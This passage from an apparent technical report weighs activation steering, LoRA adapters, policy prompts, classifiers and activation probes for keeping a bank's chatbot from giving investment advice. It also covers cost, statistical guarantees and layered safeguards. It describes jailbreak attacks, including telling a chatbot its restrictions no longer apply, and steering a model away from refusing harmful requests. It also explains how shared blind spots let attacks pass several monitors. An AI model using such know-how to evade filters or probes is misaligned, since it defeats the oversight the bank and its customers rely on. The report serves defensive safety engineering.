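| One layer | 9,194 (−10%) | 7,244 (−4%) |
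| All 28 layers | 8,991 (−12%) | 7,074 (−6%) |
| Three vectors at every layer | 8,307 (−19%) | 6,854 (−9%) |

Steering 28 layers instead of one increased the slowdown by only about two percentage points, so most of the slowdown seems to come from overhead around the addition rather than the addition itself. The slowdown was larger when only one request ran at a time. In that case, steering every layer cut the speed of short answers from 68 to 53 tokens per second.

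Better integration has since reduced these losses. Blum and colleagues tried nine interventions, including CAST, on four models with 8 to 123 billion weights, and throughput fell by 1.84 percent on average. Running six interventions together reduced throughput by 9.7 percent. A newer mode of EasySteer was about as fast as OrigaMI for a plain vector but couldn't steer conditionally. More complex interventions had to use a slower mode that reduced throughput by up to 39 percent. The bank's ban on investment advice requires conditional steering, so the bank should time the exact intervention it plans to use.

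### Long prompts and cached work

A 1,500-word policy is about 2,000 tokens, while a short question and its answer might total 220. If the model reprocessed the policy for every customer, it would perform about 32 trillion operations on the policy and 3.5 trillion on the conversation each time.

Servers avoid most of this with prefix caching, which stores the attention keys and values for text that begins every request and reuses them. In Llama 3.1 8B, these take 128 KB per token, or about 260 MB for the whole 2,000-token policy. Each new token still has to attend to the policy, which adds about a billion operations, or roughly 7 percent more computation per token.

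Steering can interfere with prefix caching. If the software adds a vector at layer 15 while the model reads the policy, the keys and values in all later layers change, so customers with the vector can't share a stored copy with customers without it. OrigaMI doesn't yet allow requests that share a cached prefix to use different interventions. LoRA has much the same problem, since text cached under one adapter is generally invalid under another.

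In principle, the bank could start steering after the policy prompt, so that the cached part is the same for everyone. The model doesn't recompute activations for cached tokens, so a condition that averages activations over the prompt would then cover only the customer's own words. A threshold chosen on full prompts might not work for those, so the bank would have to set up the condition with the cache switched on.

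*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) changes the cached keys and values once and then lets the model run normally, which avoids adding a vector to the activations at every token. The method made small models reason step by step, which is a different task from enforcing a prohibition.

Replacing a long prompt with a steering vector would save money, but the evidence on compliance favours using both, so the bank should probably budget for the prompt whether or not it uses steering.

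### Serving LoRA adapters

The bank can merge a LoRA into the model by adding the product of the LoRA's two matrices to the original weights. The merged model runs at full speed, but each version of the chatbot needs its own 16 GB copy of the model. If the bank keeps the LoRA separate, many versions can share one copy, but the server does extra work on every token.

A rank-16 LoRA kept separate from the model's weights adds about 0.5 percent more arithmetic, but the measured delay is much larger. Tran and Yu ran Qwen3-8B in vLLM with one rank-64 LoRA and one request at a time. The LoRA increased latency by 16 percent with 16-bit model weights, 26 percent with 8-bit weights and 43 percent with 4-bit weights. Compressing the weights speeds up the main model, but the LoRA still runs as a chain of small, separate GPU operations that take as long as before. Merging the LoRA into a compressed model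 is risky because rounding can erase small changes to the weights.

EpiLoRA, Tran and Yu's plug-in, runs much of the LoRA calculation while the GPU is loading the main weights. With EpiLoRA, the model was 9 to 14 percent slower on an H100 GPU than with no LoRA.

Serving many adapters at once adds to the delay. In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran batches of 256 requests on Mistral 7B, and each step took 36 milliseconds with 8 adapters and 80 milliseconds with 128. They reduced the delay by turning the adapter off partway through a reply, which raised throughput by up to three times but lowered accuracy by an average of 1.8 points on tasks such as maths and coding. *PreFT* (2026) uses adapters only while the model reads the prompt. On Llama 3.1 70B this nearly doubled throughput, both for LoRA and for adapters that edit activations. A bank that tried either method would need to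 check that its rules still held at the end of a long reply.

If the bank uses one set of rules for all customers, it can merge a single LoRA into the model and avoid these costs. The costs matter more if every department wants its own version.

Comparisons between published speeds are unreliable. Kliukovkin found that 27 papers on serving adapters compared their systems with "vLLM", but the name referred to at least five different set-ups. The steering and LoRA figures here also come from different models and GPUs, so the bank should time both on its own server.

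### What filters cost in service

Anthropic has published figures on the filters that protect its Claude models against jailbreaks, particularly attempts to get help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

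Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic then tried three designs that used less compute or were stronger. In the final one, a probe scores Claude's activations during every conversation. When that score is high, as it was for about 5.5 percent of traffic, a small language model also scores the conversation, and the system combines the two scores.

| Design | Computation compared with the earlier design | Live traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts |
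|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers (earlier design) | 100% | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| One filter that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| A small filter, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| A probe, then a filter | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.5 |

The final design would add less than 1 percent to the cost of running the model if the earlier one still added about 24 percent. This estimate is rough because the systems protected different versions of Claude.

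Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05 percent refusal rate with the original 0.38 percent. But their version of the earlier design had a rate of only 0.073 percent, so most of the improvement seems to have come from something other than the probe. The 0.05 percent includes any correct refusals, so the rate of wrong refusals could be lower.

A filter for investment advice is unlikely to give the bank such low rates. Requests for help with weapons are rare and mostly unlike other traffic, but forbidden questions about funds closely resemble permitted ones. In Choi and colleagues' test, a prompted filter blocked even some plainly permitted requests.

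The design could still suit the bank. A probe on one layer of its model takes about 8,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a filter with 4 billion weights. If the bank can steer its model, it can also run a probe, because both need the same access to activations.

### Changing a rule or replacing the model

After any of the changes below, the bank would also have to repeat its release tests.

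| Control | Changing a rule | Replacing the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Adjust the strength, or write new pairs and build a new vector | Rebuild the vectors and search again for layers, strengths and thresholds |
| LoRA | Train again, or edit the prompt if the LoRA teaches the model to follow written rules | Train again on the same examples |
| Full fine-tuning | Same as LoRA, with a longer training run | Train again on the same examples |
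| Policy prompt | Edit the text | Keep the text and adjust it if necessary |
| Filter | Edit its prompt or retrain it | Keep it, but retrain any probe |

Steering works best when the bank wants to turn an existing rule on or off. OrigaMI can disable a vector in microseconds while the server keeps running. Restarting vLLM to make the same change took 28 seconds with Llama 3.1 8B, and customers got no answers during that time. Adding a new rule takes much longer because the bank needs new contrast pairs and another search.

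Steering compares worst with a prompt when the model is replaced. A vector works only with the model it came from, and a mismatch may not cause an error. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B, for example, both have 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so a server could load a vector from one into the other and run normally, even though the vector would mean something different there. The bank should record the exact model each vector belongs to and have the software block its use with any other.

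The contrast pairs are ordinary text, so the bank can reuse them with the new model. Recomputing the vectors might take minutes, but the searches and tests could take days. Hosting an open-weight model at least lets the bank choose when to do this work.

Updates to the server can also break steering. *Undercurrent* (2026) presents a tool for reading activations in vLLM that relies on undocumented parts of the program, so it accepts only a vLLM version its developers have tested, unless the user overrides the check. vLLM can hold the residual stream in two parts that must be added together, and code that reads only the first part gets the output of the feed-forward block instead. Code that checks whether to steer could make this mistake and compare the wrong numbers with its threshold, again without causing an error.

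LoRA is easier to maintain through server updates because vLLM, SGLang and several other servers support it directly. A bank that uses steering would need an engineer to check the plug-in after each update, or would have to delay updates until the plug-in's developers had made it compatible.

### Steering in live services

No company appears to have published a first-hand account of steering activations to enforce policy in a live service, though some may do it without saying so. The production examples that Blum and colleagues cite, including Google's probes for detecting misuse of Gemini and Anthropic's work on Claude, read activations without changing them.

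Xu and colleagues call steering with EasySteer "production-ready", but their evidence is speed tests, benchmarks and sample answers. Ko and colleagues describe vLLM Hook as a developer kit and provide demonstrations. Neither group has published figures for customer complaints, outages or engineering hours, so the bank would have to estimate its running costs from its own pilot.

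## What a steered system can guarantee and what must be added to it

Steering doesn't guarantee that the bank's chatbot gives no investment advice. The bank can be certain that its software added the vector, and it can sometimes prove that an activation reached a target, but it can only estimate how often the answers comply. Any stronger guarantee about the answers has to come from other controls.

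### Three claims about a steered answer

Ordinary code adds the vector, so the bank can be certain that it was added. For each request, the server can log the model version, the vector, the layer, the strength and the score that switched steering on. The code that adds the vector should also write the log entry, because a server update can break steering without causing an error.

Arithmetic can establish whether an activation reached its target. Stolfo and colleagues' formula for the steering strength, for example, sets each activation's projection exactly to the target, apart from rounding. But this covers only one token at one layer. The next layer computes a new activation from the result, and the formula doesn't limit how far the projection then drifts.

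Whether an answer complies with a policy depends on what its few hundred tokens mean. No theorem shows that projecting the model's activations keeps an answer from being investment advice, because nobody has defined "investment advice" mathematically. The bank therefore has to collect answers, judge them and estimate how often they comply.

### What a proof about activations covers

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, extend the arithmetic from one layer to the whole model. They borrow from control theory, which engineers use to keep machines on course, and treat each layer as one step:

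*h*(next) = *φ*(*h*) + *p*

Here *φ* is the layer's own computation and *p* is the push that steering adds. Although *φ* is complicated, they found that small changes to its input have a roughly linear effect on its output, and that this effect is similar for different texts. A fixed matrix can therefore approximate each layer. A standard technique, the linear quadratic regulator, uses these matrices to plan pushes that keep the projection near its target without being larger than necessary. The push at each layer is

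*p* = (target − *h·v*) × *Kv*

where *v* is a difference-in-means direction of length 1 and *K* is a matrix computed in advance. The software measures *h* afresh at every layer, so the push shrinks as the activation nears the target.

Their theorem limits how far the activations can stray from a reference path, which is the average path of good examples through the layers. For a single layer it amounts to

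next deviation ≤ *a* × deviation + *e* + (*L*/2) × deviation²

The factor *a* is how much the layer and its correction stretch or shrink a deviation, *e* is the mismatch between the reference path and the real model, and *L* measures how nonlinear the layer is. If *a* is 0.5, *e* is 0.05 and *L* is 0.2, a deviation of 1 is at most 0.65 after one layer, 0.42 after two and 0.28 after three. If *a* is 1.2 instead, the limit grows to 1.35 after one layer and 1.85 after two, and soon becomes too large to be useful. A similar bound applies to the projection.

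Skifstad and colleagues estimated *L* from samples, so the true value could be higher for an unusual prompt. In ten test runs on Gemma 2 2B, the deviation stayed within the bound at every layer. The theorem also assumes that the controller corrects the whole deviation from the path, but their steering formula depends only on the part along *v*. The theorem covers a single pass through the model, which produces one token.

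Even steering that hits its target exactly doesn't guarantee what the model writes. This method cut the share of toxic continuations from 5.1 to 0.1 percent on Llama 3 8B and from 5.6 to 1.1 percent on Llama 3.1 70B, but didn't eliminate them. In a more revealing test, the researchers steered Gemma 2 9B away from refusing 104 harmful requests. None of its replies contained a standard refusal phrase, but only 15 gave a harmful answer. Most of the others neither refused nor did what the user asked. The bank could have the opposite problem, a chatbot that sounds reluctant but names a fund anyway.

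The bound doesn't cover side effects either. Steering Qwen2.5-32B towards truthfulness raised its combined score for truthful and informative answers from 55 to 85, but its MMLU score fell from 83 to 75.

### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Suppose the bank tests the steered chatbot on 3,000 requests and finds no violations. If the true violation rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is

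(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.1 percent. That is the 95 percent upper bound on the rate. A handy approximation for any clean test of *n* requests is 3/*n*. A rate of 0.1 percent would still mean about 1,000 violations in a million requests. Finding a single violation raises the bound to about 0.16 percent, and lowering it to ten violations in a million would take 300,000 clean tests.

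The bank can get more from its tests by concentrating on requests for advice. If 1 percent of requests are for advice, a random sample of 3,000 contains only about 30 that could easily go wrong. If the bank instead tests 3,000 requests for advice, the 0.1 percent bound applies to those requests alone. A million ordinary requests would include 10,000 requests for advice, so the bound allows about ten violations among them, plus any that arise from permitted questions.

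The tests have to be independent, though. If staff reword 30 questions a hundred times each, the result may be worth little more than 30 tests, for which the bound is about 10 percent. The bound also rises, from 0.1 to 0.125 percent, if the grader misses one violation in five.

Earlier tests of the unsteered model don't count towards the total. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved under practical assumptions that generally no text prompt can produce the same activations as steering. So the model's maker wouldn't have tested the model in these states, however many prompts it tried.

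### When customers differ from the test set

The bound applies only to requests like the ones in the test. Suppose the bank tests in English, but 5 percent of requests for advice arrive in Spanish, and the chatbot gives advice in response to 20 percent of those. The overall rate among requests for advice is then at least 1 percent, ten times the bound, and the English tests would not detect it.

Customers who search for failures are a worse problem, because they don't sample at random. If each new wording has a 0.1 percent chance of working, someone who tries 1,000 wordings has a 63 percent chance of finding one that works. They can then post it online, and everyone who copies it may succeed. *CounterSteer* (2026), which uses steering to resist instructions hidden in documents, cites a public challenge with 461,000 attacks as evidence that fixed defences weaken when attackers optimise against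 them. Testing with known attacks can't measure how often attacks that nobody has invented yet will succeed.

### Applying the same standard to the alternatives

With fine-tuning, too, the bank can prove which weights it loaded but has to estimate how often they produce compliant answers. The same is true of a policy prompt and of any filter that relies on a trained model, including the ones Choi and colleagues tested and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

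Ordinary code can be strict when the chatbot acts through a tool call, a structured request to other software. A tool call for a transfer has separate fields for the amount and the recipient, so code can apply a rule such as:

allow the transfer only if the customer's identity is verified and today's total stays within the daily limit

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a system that makes such checks just before an action takes effect. The system reads the typed fields of the call instead of the conversation, and the language model has no part in the decision. The bank can write these rules using Cedar or Open Policy Agent, which already exist for this purpose. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) discusses both.

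Code can also enforce rules about the order of steps if it keeps track of what has happened. The policy engine in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) stores a few values for each task, such as whether someone has approved it. The bank could store whether the customer has passed the identity check and let only the login system change that value, so a customer would gain nothing by persuading the chatbot that they have already logged in.

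This strictness depends on correct facts and on every transfer going through the check. *PolicyGuard* (2026), for example, reviews contracts by applying exact logic to facts that a language model has extracted from the text. If the model misreads a clause, the logic produces a wrong decision from a wrong fact.

The policy "No investment advice" has the same difficulty. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) turns a written policy into narrow questions for small models and uses code to combine the answers. For the bank, the questions might be "Does the reply name a product?" and "Does it urge the customer to buy?" The code applies its logic exactly, but the models' answers are still estimates. If each model recognises 95 percent of cases and their errors are independent, the two together recognise about 90 percent of recommendations.

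### Detectors that read activations

For rules that code can't evaluate, the bank could use a detector that reads the model's activations and blocks any request or reply that seems to break the policy. Such detectors need little extra compute because the model already produces the activations.

Paper Notes' *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* summarises a December 2025 method that measures how unusual a reply's activation is compared with those of compliant replies. Whitening rescales the activations so that compliant ones vary equally in every direction. Suppose compliant activations have two unrelated numbers that average (2, 1), with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. An activation of (5, 1) becomes (1.5, 0) after whitening, and its score is the length of that vector, 1.5. An activation of (4, 1.5) is closer to the average before whitening,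 but it becomes (1, 5) and scores 5.1, because the second number varies so little among compliant replies. The detector flags replies that score above a threshold.

On a benchmark of organisations' policies, the method's F1 ranged from 67 percent with Mistral 7B to 86 percent with Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o-mini, judging the text, scored 70 percent and took 1.47 seconds per reply, while whitening on Qwen took 0.03 seconds.

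*PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) looks for a direction in the model's activations that represents breaking the policy. The researchers compute a difference-in-means vector at each layer from 30 pairs of forbidden and permitted requests, then add up a new request's projections onto these vectors over the most useful layers. They set the threshold so that the detector flagged at most 1 of 100 permitted requests. The main test used a recipe chatbot and attacks such as telling it that its role restrictions no longer applied. The detector missed fewer than 1 percent of attacks on three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, while one trained filter missed up to 98.7 percent of one type of attack.

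The main test was easier than the bank's problem because its topics, such as recycling and recipes, were easy to tell apart. Wang and colleagues also kept only forbidden questions that the chatbot had refused before they added an attack. The results therefore show that the detector works when the model already recognises a violation, but general-purpose models often fail to recognise the kind of violation the bank needs to catch. The detector also caught all 50 attempts by an attacker who knew how it worked. By the 3/*n* rule, that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6 percent.

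*AASE* (2026), from Google, trains small probes on matched pairs to keep topic and style from influencing the result. On three company policies, the probes had AUCs of 0.97 to 1.00. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen compliant case. It measures ranking, so a high AUC doesn't show that a threshold chosen on one set of requests will work on another.

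### When forbidden and permitted requests share a topic

Schwarz (2026) tested this in *The Entanglement Wall*. He trained probes on five models with 7 to 32 billion weights to separate harmful requests from a broad range of harmless ones, using thresholds meant to catch about 95 percent of the harmful ones. He then applied the same probes and thresholds to 70 pairs of requests on the same topic, such as deploying malicious software and analysing it after an attack.

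| | Broad test | Same-topic pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.996–0.999 | 0.70–0.86 |
| Harmful requests caught | 94–98% | 94–100% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 0–1% | 69–99% |

The harmful request still scored higher than its partner in 83 to 93 percent of pairs, but this does not guarantee that a single threshold can separate harmful from harmless requests across all pairs. If the requests in one pair score 9 and 7 and those in another score 6 and 4, both pairs are in the right order, but any threshold low enough to catch the 6 also blocks the harmless 7. The other kinds of classifier Schwarz tried blocked at most 21 percent of the harmless requests but caught only 20 to 67 percent of the harmful ones.

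Training on same-topic pairs largely solved the problem in the three models tested. AUC rose to at least 0.98, and the average of the two error rates fell to between 4 and 11 percent. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUC of 0.955 after similar training, so word counts alone captured much of the distinction. The bank should train any detector on pairs like "What does the bond fund charge?" and "Should I buy the bond fund?", and compare it with a simple text classifier before paying for access to activations.

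Such training won't give the detector facts that aren't in the text. If only the bank's licensed advisers, and not its customers, may discuss recommendations, the login system has to supply the user's role to the detector.

### A layered design for the bank

The bank can combine its controls so that each one covers a failure that another leaves open.

| Layer | Job | Failure it catches | What it can miss |
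|---|---|---|---|
| Policy prompt | States the bank's rules | The model doesn't know a rule | Rules the model reads but doesn't follow |
| Conditional steering | Pushes towards declining when a request asks for advice | The prompted model would give advice anyway | Requests that score below the threshold |
| Text filter | Has a separate model read the reply before the customer does | The steered chatbot still recommends a fund | Advice that resembles product information |
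| Permission check | Tests each action against identity and account records | The chatbot attempts a forbidden transfer | Anything the chatbot only writes |
| Log | Records requests, replies and decisions | A violation got past the other layers | It stops nothing at the time |

Suppose a customer disguises a request for investment advice by asking which fund a character in a novel should buy. The prompted model fails to detect the disguise, and the request scores too low to switch on steering, so the chatbot replies that the character should choose the growth fund. The filter may still block the reply, because the recommendation is plainer there than in the request. If it doesn't, and the customer then asks the chatbot to move $3,000 into the fund, the permission check will enforce the daily limit but can't undo the advice.

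### Layers that can fail together

Adding layers helps most when the layers fail on different requests. Suppose steering and a filter each miss 100 of 1,000 forbidden requests. If their errors are independent, about ten requests get past both. If the filter is a probe that uses the same activations as the steering condition, it may miss the same 100 requests, in which case all 100 get through.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) gives a general argument for why this happens. A defence that acts only when one layer's activation looks different from those of harmless requests can't respond to an attack whose activation looks harmless at that layer. This applies to CAST, AlphaSteer and a probe at the same layer, regardless of how each does the calculation. Errors in the evaluation code undermined the paper's original experiments, but the argument doesn't depend on those experiments.

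A filter that runs a different model on the text is less likely to miss the same requests, though the same disguised wording could still get past it. The bank can measure the overlap by sending the same forbidden requests through every safeguard and counting those that pass them all. Multiplying the separate miss rates would underestimate that number because the safeguards can share weaknesses.

Steering can also distort the output of a probe at a later layer, because the added vector changes the activations the probe reads. The bank should place the probe before the steered layer or set its threshold with steering on.

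Some attacks are easier to detect across many prompts than in a single one. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* tests whether the activations for a batch of incoming prompts differ by more than chance from those for traffic known to be free of attacks. This could reveal a customer trying hundreds of wordings, or a change in what customers ask that makes the bank's old test results less relevant. The test still relies on activations, so the bank should also watch for simpler signs, such as one account sending many similar questions.

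### Recording which rules applied

An auditor can't tell from a log of steering vectors and strengths why the bank allowed a reply. *PolicyLLM*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, addresses this by turning a written policy into decision graphs. Z3, a program that checks whether logical conditions can all hold at once, validates the graphs. The system then applies them to the model's outputs and records each decision.

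The log is hash-chained, which means each entry includes a short code computed from the previous entry. If someone alters an old entry, the codes after it no longer match. The bank could add to each entry its steering settings and a code identifying the policy version in force.

The decisions are less dependable than the log. *PolicyLLM* had the best results of ten methods on a test of policy compliance, but with a recall of 0.72 and a precision of 0.77, it missed 28 percent of what it should have found, and 23 percent of what it did find was wrong. *Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) reports an even wider gap, with a system that produced complete audit records for all 600 test tasks but got the exact answer right on only 53.8 percent.

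A complete log still lets the bank estimate compliance from real conversations. Staff could read 3,000 randomly chosen replies each quarter. If they find no violations, the 0.1 percent bound applies to that quarter's traffic, whatever language or wording customers used. To find rare failures sooner, staff could also read every reply to a request that scored just below the steering threshold, and keep those results separate from the random sample.
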